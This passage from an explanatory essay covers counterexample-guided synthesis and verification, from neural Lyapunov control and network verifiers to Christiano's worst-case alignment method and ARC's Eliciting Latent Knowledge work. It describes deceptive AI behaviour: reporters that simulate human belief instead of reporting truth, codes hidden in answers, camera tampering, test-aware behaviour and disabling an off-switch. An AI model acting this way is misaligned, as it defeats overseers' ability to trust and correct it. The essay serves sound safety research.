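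The bound no longer holds if the test cases differ from the cases in use. If 1% of uses, or 10,000 in every million, are of a kind that never appears in the tests, then no number of clean tests limits the failure rate on those uses. An AI model may also behave differently when a prompt resembles a test. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. The benchmark results could make such a model look safer than it is in use.

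The bound also doesn't hold if developers tuned the candidate on the same tests. CEGIS always tunes candidates on its stored tests, since each new candidate must pass all of them. Passing them therefore gives no estimate of the failure rate on other inputs. A program that has memorised the answers to 1,000 tests passes all of them and may fail on every other input.

Running new tests for each candidate solves only part of this problem. A candidate that fails in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 new tests. If a loop tries 20 such candidates, each on its own 300 tests, on average one will pass by chance, and the loop will stop. Keeping 95% confidence over up to 20 attempts raises the bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 6/n.

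These figures assume that the tester recognises every failure. If it recognises only half of the failures in its tests, 1,000 clean results give a bound of 0.6% instead of 0.3%, and if nobody knows what share it recognises, they give no bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about a city with no reported burglaries, where the zero means little unless nearly everyone responds truthfully.

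## Does the loop work on neural networks when the requirement is exact?

Developers usually test a neural network on a sample of inputs, and finding no failures in the sample can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. If the requirement is a formula, a solver can search a whole region of inputs for counterexamples, and the loop can end in a proof that there are none. Control engineering has the clearest examples.

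### Training a controller together with its proof

A controller is a rule that steers a physical system, such as a motor that keeps a pendulum upright. The system's state x is a list of numbers (for a pendulum, its angle and how fast the angle is changing), and x = 0 is the state where it should come to rest. Engineers want to know that the system will return to rest from every state in some region. They can't simulate every starting state, but they can look for a Lyapunov function V, which gives each state a number that behaves like energy. On a region D, it must satisfy three conditions:

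- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in D
- V̇(x) < 0 for every other x in D

V̇(x) is the rate at which V changes as the system passes through x. It is the sum of ∂V/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dt over all the state variables, so it depends on the equations of motion and on the controller. Because V keeps falling and is lowest at the equilibrium, a system that starts close enough must settle there. If all the states with V(x) ≤ β lie inside D, they form a region of attraction, which the system cannot leave because V cannot rise.

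This is again a problem of one candidate and all cases, since a single controller and a single V must work in every state. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, solve it with a loop in which a small neural network computes V:

1. **Train.** Adjust the controller and the network to reduce the average of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) over a set of sampled states, plus V(0)². Each term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation.
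2. **Check.** Ask the solver dReal for a state where V(x) ≤ 0 or V̇(x) ≥ 0.
3. **Add.** If it returns such a state, add it to the training set and go back to step 1. If none exists, stop.

A system with one state variable, simpler than any in the paper, shows the loop at work. Left alone, the system moves at the rate dx/dt = −x + x³. The controller adds −kx, and the learner chooses the strength k. With V(x) = x², the third condition becomes

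V̇(x) = −2x²(1 + k − x²) < 0,

which holds only where x² < 1 + k. Let D run from −2 to 2, and suppose the first samples all lie between −0.8 and 0.8. With k = 0, every sample meets the condition.

| Round | Strength k | Checker's report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fails at x = 1.5, which needs k > 1.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | fails at x = 1.8, which needs k > 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.5 | fails at x = 1.9, which needs k > 2.61 |
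| 4 | 3.5 | no failure exists |

A counterexample at state x rules out every k up to x² − 1, which is far more than the one candidate that failed. The worst states, −2 and 2, rule out every k up to 3, so any k above 3 is correct.

When dReal reports that no state violates the conditions, it is correct, but a state it returns as a counterexample can be spurious because it may violate only a slightly stricter version of the conditions. In the sign-function sketch, one false counterexample excluded the only correct program. A false counterexample does less damage here because dReal supplies only the state, and the training formula measures whether the candidate violates a condition there.

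Chang and colleagues tested the method on four systems:

| System | State variables | Training iterations | Checking time (pendulum = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 430 | 1 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 610 | 0.3 |
| Hovering ducted-fan aircraft | 6 | 3,000 | 85 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 4,000 | 760 |

They report regions of attraction 300% to 600% larger than those of a standard linear controller. The proofs have small exceptions. The check skips a tiny ball around the rest point, where rounding errors would interfere, and the researchers slightly relaxed the conditions for the two harder systems to avoid numerical trouble in the solver. Checking time can also rise quickly, even though no system has more than six state variables.

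This loop is not guaranteed to stop, because there are infinitely many candidates and training may not find a correct one. In *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017) proved that an earlier loop, which searches among polynomials, does converge. It uses each counterexample, along with a demonstration of how to act in that state, to eliminate a set of candidates. Networks are more flexible than polynomials, which matters because some simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

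Later work has changed both the checker and the candidate space. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) finds violations with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method. It then either adds them to the training set or adjusts the networks to shrink the worst violation directly. During training, *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) moves a state step by step in the direction that makes the violation larger, which avoids the heavy computation of exact solvers. This search is the weak kind of counterexample query, so a proof still requires a sound check at the end.

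*PolarNet* (2026) instead restricts the candidates to networks with only one point where the slope of V is zero. V̇ is the slope of V multiplied by the system's velocity, so a second such point would have V̇ = 0 and break the third condition. The design rules out that failure before training begins, much as a programmer's sketch rules out programs with the wrong structure.

### Checking a network that already exists

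Often the network already exists, and engineers only want to know whether it meets a requirement. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has 300 hidden neurons, takes five numbers such as the other aircraft's distance and speed, and scores five pieces of advice, including "strong left" and "clear of conflict". One requirement is that the advice be "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away.

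The neurons make this hard to check. Each one outputs max(0, z), written ReLU(z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is either off or passes z on. Once we know which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear function and easy to analyse, but 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. The early solver Reluplex made these networks a benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2025 competition, three tools each settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 requirements and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

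The best current tools calculate bounds and split the problem where the bounds are too loose. For example, a network might compute y = ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, with the requirement that y never exceeds 2.5. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so y ≤ 3, which is too loose to prove the requirement. But the two neurons are never both active. If the tool splits the range at 0, the bound is 1 on the right half and 2 on the left half, which proves the requirement. As in CEGAR, the tool starts from an overestimate and refines it only where it is too coarse.

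Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, apply CEGAR itself by merging neurons. They consider requirements that the output must stay below some limit, so merging is safe if it never lowers the output. This example uses weights from their paper, with inputs a and b between 0 and 1:

```
Original:  y = 8 × ReLU(4a − b) + 4 × ReLU(2a − 3b)
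Merged:    y = 12 × ReLU(4a − b)
```

For each input, the merged neuron takes the larger of the two incoming weights (4 instead of 2, and −1 instead of −3). Its outgoing weight is 8 + 4 = 12. The original network's highest output is 40, at a = 1 and b = 0, where the merged network gives 48. If the limit is 50, the merged network passes, so the original must pass too. If the limit is 45, the checker may return a = 1 and b = 0 as a counterexample. The original gives 40 on that input, so the counterexample is spurious and the tool separates the two neurons again.

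Taking the larger weights works only for neurons that raise the output when their value rises. The tool therefore first sorts neurons by their effect and splits those with mixed effects into copies, which can turn 300 neurons into 1,200. It then merges them down to at most four per hidden layer, or 24 in an ACAS Xu network. Refinement had undone most of this merging by the time a check finished, leaving an average of 269 neurons, compared with 310 in the original network, including inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues still found that, in most cases, their method was significantly faster than the same verifier without merging. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) reports that a later CEGAR method runs 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than theirs.

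### How large a network can a verifier handle?

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters, the numbers set by training, to 138 million (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows how α,β-CROWN, the winning tool in both 2025 and 2026, did on six of the same benchmarks in 2025.

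| Network | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function for a drone | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Network size alone is a poor guide to how hard verification is. The tool settled every check on the largest network, VGG16, but left more than a third undecided on transformers about 2,000 times smaller. However, the benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Some VGG16 checks vary only one pixel, while the designers of the transformer benchmark removed images that were easy to verify or that a quick attack could break. They also limited the transformers to two or three layers, because transformers have more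 kinds of non-linear operation than simpler networks and are harder to bound.

Language models are transformers too, and far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG16. The requirements also cover much less than a language model's users would care about. Each transformer check covers a single image and every variation of it in which no pixel changes by more than 1/255 of its range, so a proof for one image doesn't carry over to a different image.

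A verifier can also be wrong because of a programming error, even when its method is sound. A 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 checks, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose own team built the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. Two other tools, NeuralSAT and CORA, wrongly reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the checks, respectively.

Unproven claims of safety matter more as language models begin to write the checkers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Its ranking suggests that a language model can help produce a competitive verifier quickly. The competition organisers can catch a false counterexample because they check each one by running the network on it. But they don't require a proof when a tool reports that no counterexample exists,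 and Kaulen and colleagues describe such a rule as a longer-term goal. Unless the organisers already know the answer, they can detect a false claim of safety only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Which alignment requirements can be stated exactly?

Of these benchmarks, the sentence filters come closest to an alignment requirement. One of them is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways and found the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists. The network must classify every point in that box correctly.

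This requirement is exact, but it replaces a vaguer one about meaning. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, so some of the 647 counterexamples may never occur in use. A new rewording may also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces its inputs.

A more ambitious requirement is that an AI system should let people correct it or switch it off, which alignment researchers call corrigibility. An exact version from 2025 gives an agent five separate scores, in strict order of priority:

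1. deferring to the human
2. keeping the off-switch usable
3. being truthful
4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task

No gain on a lower-ranked score can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked one. If designers added all the scores into one total, with 100 points for preserving the off-switch, a task worth 101 points would justify disabling it. With the strict ordering, the agent's best policy is provably corrigible in a simplified game where neither the human nor the agent sees everything. The result extends to many rounds. If the agent learns or plans imperfectly, the bound on its chance of failure grows in proportion to the errors.

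With strict priorities, an agent that calculates expected outcomes might consider only its first priority and never get to its task, because almost any action slightly changes the long-run chance that humans stay in control. The four safety scores address this known problem by testing only the next action. For example, waiting for approval and acting after the human has approved both fully satisfy the first score. That solves the problem for the mathematical agent, but developers would still need a way to train a real system to judge its actions so narrowly.

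The list also doesn't mention keeping people alive. The fourth score can cover this, since killing everyone is irreversible, and designers can add it as a separate condition. But a person has to notice this kind of omission, because a checker only compares the agent's behaviour with the specification.

### Does a proof about a model hold in the real world?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes proofs of this kind as a general approach to AI safety. It calls for three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence that their system is safe. Neural Lyapunov control already has all three components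 on a small scale: the equations of motion are the world model, the three conditions on V are the specification, and dReal is the verifier.

The proposal argues that systems with such guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems that lack them. The competition results do not yet support this for general-purpose AI, because the largest network in them is much smaller than a language model and the proofs cover only small sets of inputs.

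A more basic objection is that the proof covers only the modelled world. The drone benchmark's designers trained a neural network to imitate a drone and used it as the equations of motion. The 68 proofs are about this imitation, and a real drone may move differently. Rounding can also make a proof differ from what happens on a real computer. Many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the requirement on one machine and not on another.

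A world model can be inexact, like the simplified models in CEGAR, as long as it leaves out no real behaviour. In the one-variable example, suppose engineers know only that the motion is −x + cx³, with c somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The controller with k = 3.5 was correct for c = 1, but it fails at x = 2 if c = 1.2. A checker that searches over c as well as x would find this failure, and k = 4 works for every c in the range. *Neural-NPV Control* similarly trains its networks over combinations of states and system parameters.

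The proof then depends on whether c lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which engineers can measure. They can also keep measuring while the system runs and switch to a backup controller if c leaves the range. For an AI system that advises people or writes software, the world model would need comparable limits on how people and other programs respond, and nobody knows how to measure those.

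## How have alignment proposals been developed through counterexamples?

Nobody can run the formal loop on a general-purpose AI system without a world model that covers how people respond. Christiano runs a version of it on paper, alternating between proposing training methods and telling stories of how they could fail. He is concerned with egregious misalignment, his term for cases where an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct its behaviour.

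A proposal also fails if it is uncompetitive. Christiano compares each one with an "unaligned benchmark", a system that developers could build if they ignored the risk. If a safe method costs far more than the benchmark or produces a much weaker system, someone would probably build the benchmark instead.

### Why work on the worst case?

Whether a training method is safe usually depends on what neural networks learn, how they behave in new situations, and how both change as the networks grow. Christiano wants a method that works however those facts turn out. He accepts that this is much harder and may be impossible, but he thinks it makes the research easier in some ways. Finding one story of failure takes less time than working out how a method would behave in practice. He can also study simple, extreme cases, because the method has to handle those too. And a method that works across a wide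 range of these stories has a good chance of working on AI systems nobody has foreseen.

In his 2021 essay on the method, Paul Christiano put the chance of finding a proposal with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Even then, he didn't expect a proof of safety, but at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a story, followed by a great deal of experimental work. His method therefore uses a weak kind of checker, which can report that nobody has found a failure but can't show that none exists.

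He would also count a clear negative result as a success. If every method fails, researchers may be able to combine the stories to explain why alignment is so hard and what else would have to be true of the world for any method to work. CEGIS can also end with a negative result, but only once every candidate has failed a test, and nobody can list every possible way to train an AI system.

### Three proposals and how they failed

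Christiano illustrates the method with three proposals from his own work.

| Proposal | Failure story | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Human feedback.** People rate videos of predicted outcomes, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. | The system tampers with the cameras, and the faked video earns a higher rating than any real outcome. | Train AI assistants that help people evaluate plans. |
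| **Iterated amplification.** The assistants break a hard evaluation into pieces small enough for people to judge. | The system's model of the world contains facts that the assistants cannot work out piece by piece. | Look for a model that people can understand and use themselves. |
| **Imitative generalization.** A search picks the understandable model that best helps people predict the data. | The best model describes the world in terms too low-level to reveal anything people care about. | None in the essay. |

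In the camera story, a system understands the world better than the people who rate its plans, so some plans would gain influence in ways that are obvious to the system but invisible to the raters. Christiano tests the story by adding detail. The system might change some configuration files, creating security holes that people don't understand, and send an email that looks harmless but enlists an outside attacker. He thinks something like this is likely eventually but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only has to be consistent with what he knows.

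Iterated amplification can fail because of how the system acquired its knowledge. Suppose it learned a model of physics by searching through a huge number of possible models for one that fits a large collection of videos. The model can predict events off camera, such as what code a computer in another room is running. The assistants can't reconstruct this knowledge, because the search took far more computation than they can do when answering a question and produced too many intermediate results to store. Translation raises a similar problem if the supervisors speak only one of the two languages and the system learned the other from a large amount of text. Developers who refuse to use the physics model lose out to those who do, but trusting it could lead them to approve a plan in which computers off camera fake the video.

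Imitative generalization avoids this by searching only among models that people can understand. In Christiano's first story of how it could fail, a model that simulates every atom might predict the video perfectly without specifying which atoms make up a person. Adding that information would make the model more complicated but no better at predicting, so the search would leave it out.

This story turned out to be impossible, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world and would have to simulate itself atom by atom. Christiano then changed the story so that the system reasons about some things in broad terms, but its concepts are still lower-level than human ones, or simply alien. The same problem arises in this version, and he found no contradiction in it.

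Checking a story in this way is CEGAR's replay test done by hand, and the atomic simulation was a spurious counterexample. But CEGAR works from a complete description of the real system, so its replay can be conclusive. A story about the world always has more details to fill in, so Christiano has to stop and judge whether it is plausible, and other researchers may disagree.

### The guarded diamond

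In all three failures, a system has information its supervisors lack. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this a separate research problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano's research organisation, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They ask how to train a model to report facts that it relies on but that its normal output doesn't reveal.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many moving parts, often through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. One part of the AI system, the predictor, takes a proposed sequence and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system chooses actions whose videos look good. But if a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. To predict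 that video correctly, the predictor must somehow have taken the picture into account.

The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it on situations simple enough for them to be sure of the answer, and hope it also answers truthfully in harder ones.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net. This is a network of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, that gives the probability of each value in light of the evidence. The human's network might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Two very different reporters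 could then result from the training:

- The **direct translator** finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the human's terms.
- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ in only one of these four situations:

| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
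|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, empty stand on camera | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond gone, obvious tampering | Yes | No | No |
| Diamond gone, tampering that no person could detect | No | No | Yes |

CEGIS could tell two such candidates apart by adding another test. Here the last row would be that test, but people can't label it correctly without the information the reporter is supposed to give them. If they tried, they would label it "yes", and training would penalise the direct translator for a correct answer.

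### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues describe their search for a better method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who describes a world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works in that world. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder can then challenge the breaker's story by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction. The builder needs a new strategy if the story holds up; otherwise, the breaker needs a new story.

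To win, the breaker needs a clear case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and "knows" that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, so they rely on cases like the vault, where the model predicts what the camera will show by working out that a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, but still reports that the diamond is there.

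The builder first tries to repair the proposal by getting correct labels for situations that would fool an observer. One way is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the results. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while an observer checks only for weaknesses 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gives a wrong answer in training. But a reporter that imitates an ideal observer, who checks for all 100, passes every test and still misses an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

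The builder could then use AI assistants to expand what people know, so that the operator can carry out and label such attacks too. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work well. The breaker replies that acquiring knowledge by training a large network may take less compute than any process that people can follow. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might need much less compute than one that can also explain why. If the builder can use only about as much compute as the unaligned benchmark, the predictor may still contain knowledge that people and their assistants don't have.

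Imitative generalization would close this gap by giving people the best model that the same budget can find. But the best model may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", a failure Christiano had already described in his essay. People could use it to predict the video and still not know how to label what happened in the room.

### Penalising the wrong reporter

Another approach is to leave the labels alone and add a penalty based on how the reporter works. Training can then minimise the number of wrong answers plus this penalty. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so training would choose the one with the lower penalty. Löding and colleagues could safely prefer simple candidates because a sound checker rejects the wrong ones. Here nobody can check the final choice, so the penalty must be lower for the right reporter.

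A penalty on complexity seems promising, since the human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator needs only to locate certain concepts in the predictor. Let H be the complexity of the human simulator and T(n) that of the direct translator for a predictor with n variables. The penalty chooses the direct translator only if

T(n) < H.

H doesn't depend on the predictor's size, but T(n) may grow with it. The builder must choose a penalty before the breaker chooses the world, and the breaker can choose a world where n is large enough that T(n) exceeds H. Christiano and colleagues concede that the physical world is only finitely complex, so their example, in which the predictor works with ever smaller units of matter, can't continue forever. They add that translation may already be complex for existing networks.

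A penalty on computation time faces a similar problem but is more promising for the builder. The direct translator can reuse the results of the predictor's hard computation, whereas the human simulator has to reason through the human model for every question. The breaker must assume that this reasoning is easy for the questions used in training. Both reporters may fail on harder questions, such as what an encrypted message says. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some set of training questions would give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

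The builder can also use the order of the calculation. The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes the final video, so an honest reporter could answer early, while the human simulator would have to wait for the video. The builder therefore penalizes the reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it needs. The counterexample is a careful thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond forever, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point in the calculation, the predictor has determined that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as the predictor has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can finish sooner than an honest one.

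Two further penalties target what the human simulator ignores:

- **Working with many predictors.** The direct translator depends on details of one predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal. The human simulator needs only the video, so it would work with many predictors, and the penalty would count against it. But a modified human simulator could first check that it is connected to the expected predictor and give nonsense answers otherwise. This check is cheap to describe if the predictor consists of a few simple laws applied to a vast number of atoms.
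- **Inconsistency between situations.** A reporter looks suspicious if it reports tampering in one situation and not in an almost identical one where the tampering is harder to see. But training on this penalty might produce a reporter whose answers merely look consistent to people. Christiano and colleagues call their own argument for this counterexample "very far from watertight".

Each repair made the remaining failure more specific. For all of the penalties to fail, the predictor must be enormous yet simple to describe, translation must take a lot of computation, and reasoning in the human model must take little. People's beliefs must also sometimes be predictable before the facts are. Nobody knows how likely a real system is to have all these features.

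### The 2022 prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to act as the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) that handled every counterexample found so far. An entry only had to force ARC to invent a new counterexample, not solve the problem. If ARC published a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to handle it too, as in CEGIS.

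The rules listed nine features of the hard case, and entrants had to handle all nine together or argue that some were impossible. Several came from the penalties described above. Others ruled out ideas that people outside the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already suggested. ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes two hopes behind those ideas: that extra sensors or experiments would expose tampering, and that hidden tampering would resemble the visible kind. The contest's hard case therefore included tampering that no later action could reveal, and tampering with no human-recognisable similarity to the visible kind.

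ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No entry won the top prize of $50,000. ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. The main ones were:

| Strategy | Counterexample | Highest award |
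|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state as a random number to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible | Honourable mention |
| Penalise reporters that are useful for predicting human beliefs | A human simulator so scrambled that no other program can make use of its workings | Honourable mention |
| Reward answers that help another AI system with a task | The reporter hides a code in its answers | Prize |
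| Penalise large changes in the answers when the predictor's state barely changes | A tiny change, such as adding "not" to a stored sentence, can reverse the facts | Prize |
| Penalise reporters that use many parts of the predictor | Fewer parts may be enough to determine what people will believe than what is true | Prize |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compression keeps only what a person would conclude | Prize |
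| Alter the predictor to change one answer, then check whether the other answers still make sense | The reporter detects the alteration and simulates a person answering a "what if" question | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors | The predictor adds a new way of making predictions, and a human simulator is the simplest reporter for it | Prize |

When entries rewarded the reporter for answers useful to another AI system, ARC chose between a prize and an honourable mention according to how much its counterexample had to assume. The reporter could pass information to the other system through its choice of words, without telling people anything true about the vault. ARC thought this would almost always be possible, so entries it defeated this way received only an honourable mention. Better entries restricted the form of the answers and checked that they agreed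 with one another. To defeat those, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in a consistent but false account of the world. The reporter could do this with facts that the camera doesn't settle, such as events on the far side of the moon or, more seriously, whether any tampering has occurred. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes to the entries that required it.

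Some counterexamples defeated several strategies at once. The scrambled human simulator broke three ways of recognising a reporter that models people and two proposals to penalise reporters that are easy to adapt to other predictors. The careful thief from the 2021 work defeated most attempts to limit which parts of the predictor a reporter could use. In this respect the informal loop did better than basic CEGIS, where a counterexample may rule out little more than the candidate that failed on it.

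Many of these refutations depend on the assumption that human simulation is much simpler and faster than direct translation. If so, a dishonest reporter can include scrambling or a test for interference and still be simpler and faster than an honest one. Many of the strategies might work if the assumption is false for real networks. The contest couldn't test the assumption because ARC judged the proposals on paper.

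The Alignment Research Center (ARC) was surprised by how similar the entries to its ELK contest were and found that most used approaches it had already considered. This similarity is weak evidence that the contest covered most of the possible strategies, because all the entrants worked from the same report and list of counterexamples and so were likely to have similar ideas. Many may also have been new to the problem. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire.

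### What came out of the loop?

No proposal survived as a worst-case solution. When the Alignment Research Center announced the contest, it could describe a failure for every strategy it had thought of, and the contest results include counterexamples to the families of proposals that won prizes. Two counterexamples from 2021, to the penalties on computation time and inconsistency, remained arguments that a failure was possible. No one demonstrated that a bad reporter would incur a lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues considered both penalties open to further work.

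Researchers stopped treating the earlier proposals as complete solutions but kept using them as components. Christiano and colleagues sketched a plan in 2021 that would use imitative generalization and amplification to find a highly capable model of the world. A solution to the reporting problem would let people ask the model about things they care about, so they could judge possible futures by what would really happen instead of by how it would look on camera. Christiano and colleagues believed that the reporting problem contained much of the plan's difficulty.

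They had hoped for significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists, and 25% that a year's work would bring major progress that changed their picture of the problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) later proved a negative result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No training strategy based on feedback about an agent's behaviour alone can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This is plausible given the two reporters, which behave identically in training and so receive identical feedback.

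The theorem supports the suspicion ARC had stated in the contest rules that better data alone would not be enough and a solution would have to examine the model's internal structure. It partly achieves Christiano's second kind of success, because it turns a recurring failure story into a proof about a whole class of methods. The theorem doesn't cover the penalties, which depend on how a reporter computes its answers. It shows only that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee an honest agent, and such training might still produce one in many cases.

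The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) own research also moved towards the model's internal workings. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond example, but the problem is now to tell whether the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason. Normally, it stays on camera because its atoms hold together under small disturbances. If a thief replaced it with an atom-for-atom copy, the video would be the same, but this explanation would no longer apply. A program that could recognise the normal explanation could therefore raise an alarm when it didn't apply, without first translating the predictor's concepts into human ones.

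*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that nobody has yet turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture. It describes the idea as mostly set aside while ARC works on estimating how often a model will fail without waiting for examples of failure. This newer work faces a problem similar to the contest's scrambled human simulator. If training could scramble a network's workings so thoroughly that no practical analysis could make sense of them, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

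## Who decides whether a failure story is a counterexample?

In its contest, ARC both invented the counterexamples and decided which entries they defeated. CEGIS needs no such judge. If the checker reports that a sign function fails on 5, anyone can run the program on 5 and compare the output with the specification. A failure story has no program to run and no formal specification, so someone has to decide whether the story could happen and whether it would count as misalignment if it did.

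### A story that fits every proposal

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised this difficulty in the comments on Christiano's 2021 essay. He liked the method but doubted that he could use it himself. His main worry about AI training is that nobody fully controls which patterns of thought a model learns, or how those patterns behave in new circumstances. He could raise that worry against any proposal, so a loop that counted it as a counterexample would never accept one.

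Christiano replied that the worry was not yet a story, because a story has to end with something bad happening. Shah then offered one with blanks in it:

1. Developers train a model M to do a task X, using a method A.
2. When they design A, they fail to consider some circumstance C.
3. The model learns a rule of thumb H that works in every circumstance they did consider but fails in C.
4. C happens, and the system does something unsafe.

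Shah couldn't fill in the details for developers who have AI assistants, since they could presumably think of anything he could. But his outline still seemed to pass Christiano's test, which requires that some way of filling in the details be consistent with everything he knows about the world.

Christiano said this is basically where he starts. He then asks what about H and C leads to harm. He usually begins by describing the model that training produced, which must behave well on the training data and badly somewhere else. Next he attacks his own story, for example by arguing that training would have produced some other model instead, because that model would do even better in training or be easier to learn. If the story survives, he adds detail and attacks it again. He stops when he finds a contradiction or becomes convinced that someone could fill in the rest.

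Christiano grants that deciding when to stop takes discretion. A complete story would give the value of every parameter in the model, and there could be a billion, so he makes a story more concrete only a limited number of times before accepting that it seems plausible enough. Shah answered that they didn't really disagree, but that he couldn't yet reproduce Christiano's intuitions about when to stop. This is a serious limitation for a checker, because researchers who can't repeat the check have to take its result on trust.

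The history of iterated amplification, the second of Christiano's three proposals, shows how much discretion researchers have. Shah recalled that people had raised the translation problem around 2016, and asked Christiano why it had later become a reason to work on a different algorithm. Christiano said he treats a failure story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, and that he had probably always been able to tell one about amplification. Yet until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. He could conclude from a plausible failure story that the proposal was incomplete, but not whether to repair or replace it, and he saw no clean line between the two.

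### How strict should the test be?

Another commenter set out five standards that developers might apply to a training method:

| Standard | Developers are satisfied when |
|---|---|
| Naive | they can explain how the method is supposed to work |
| Typical case | they have looked hard for failures, and failure doesn't seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst case | they have looked hard and can't think of a plausible failure |
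| Ordinary paranoia | they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible |
| Security mindset | they can also argue that the method won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true |

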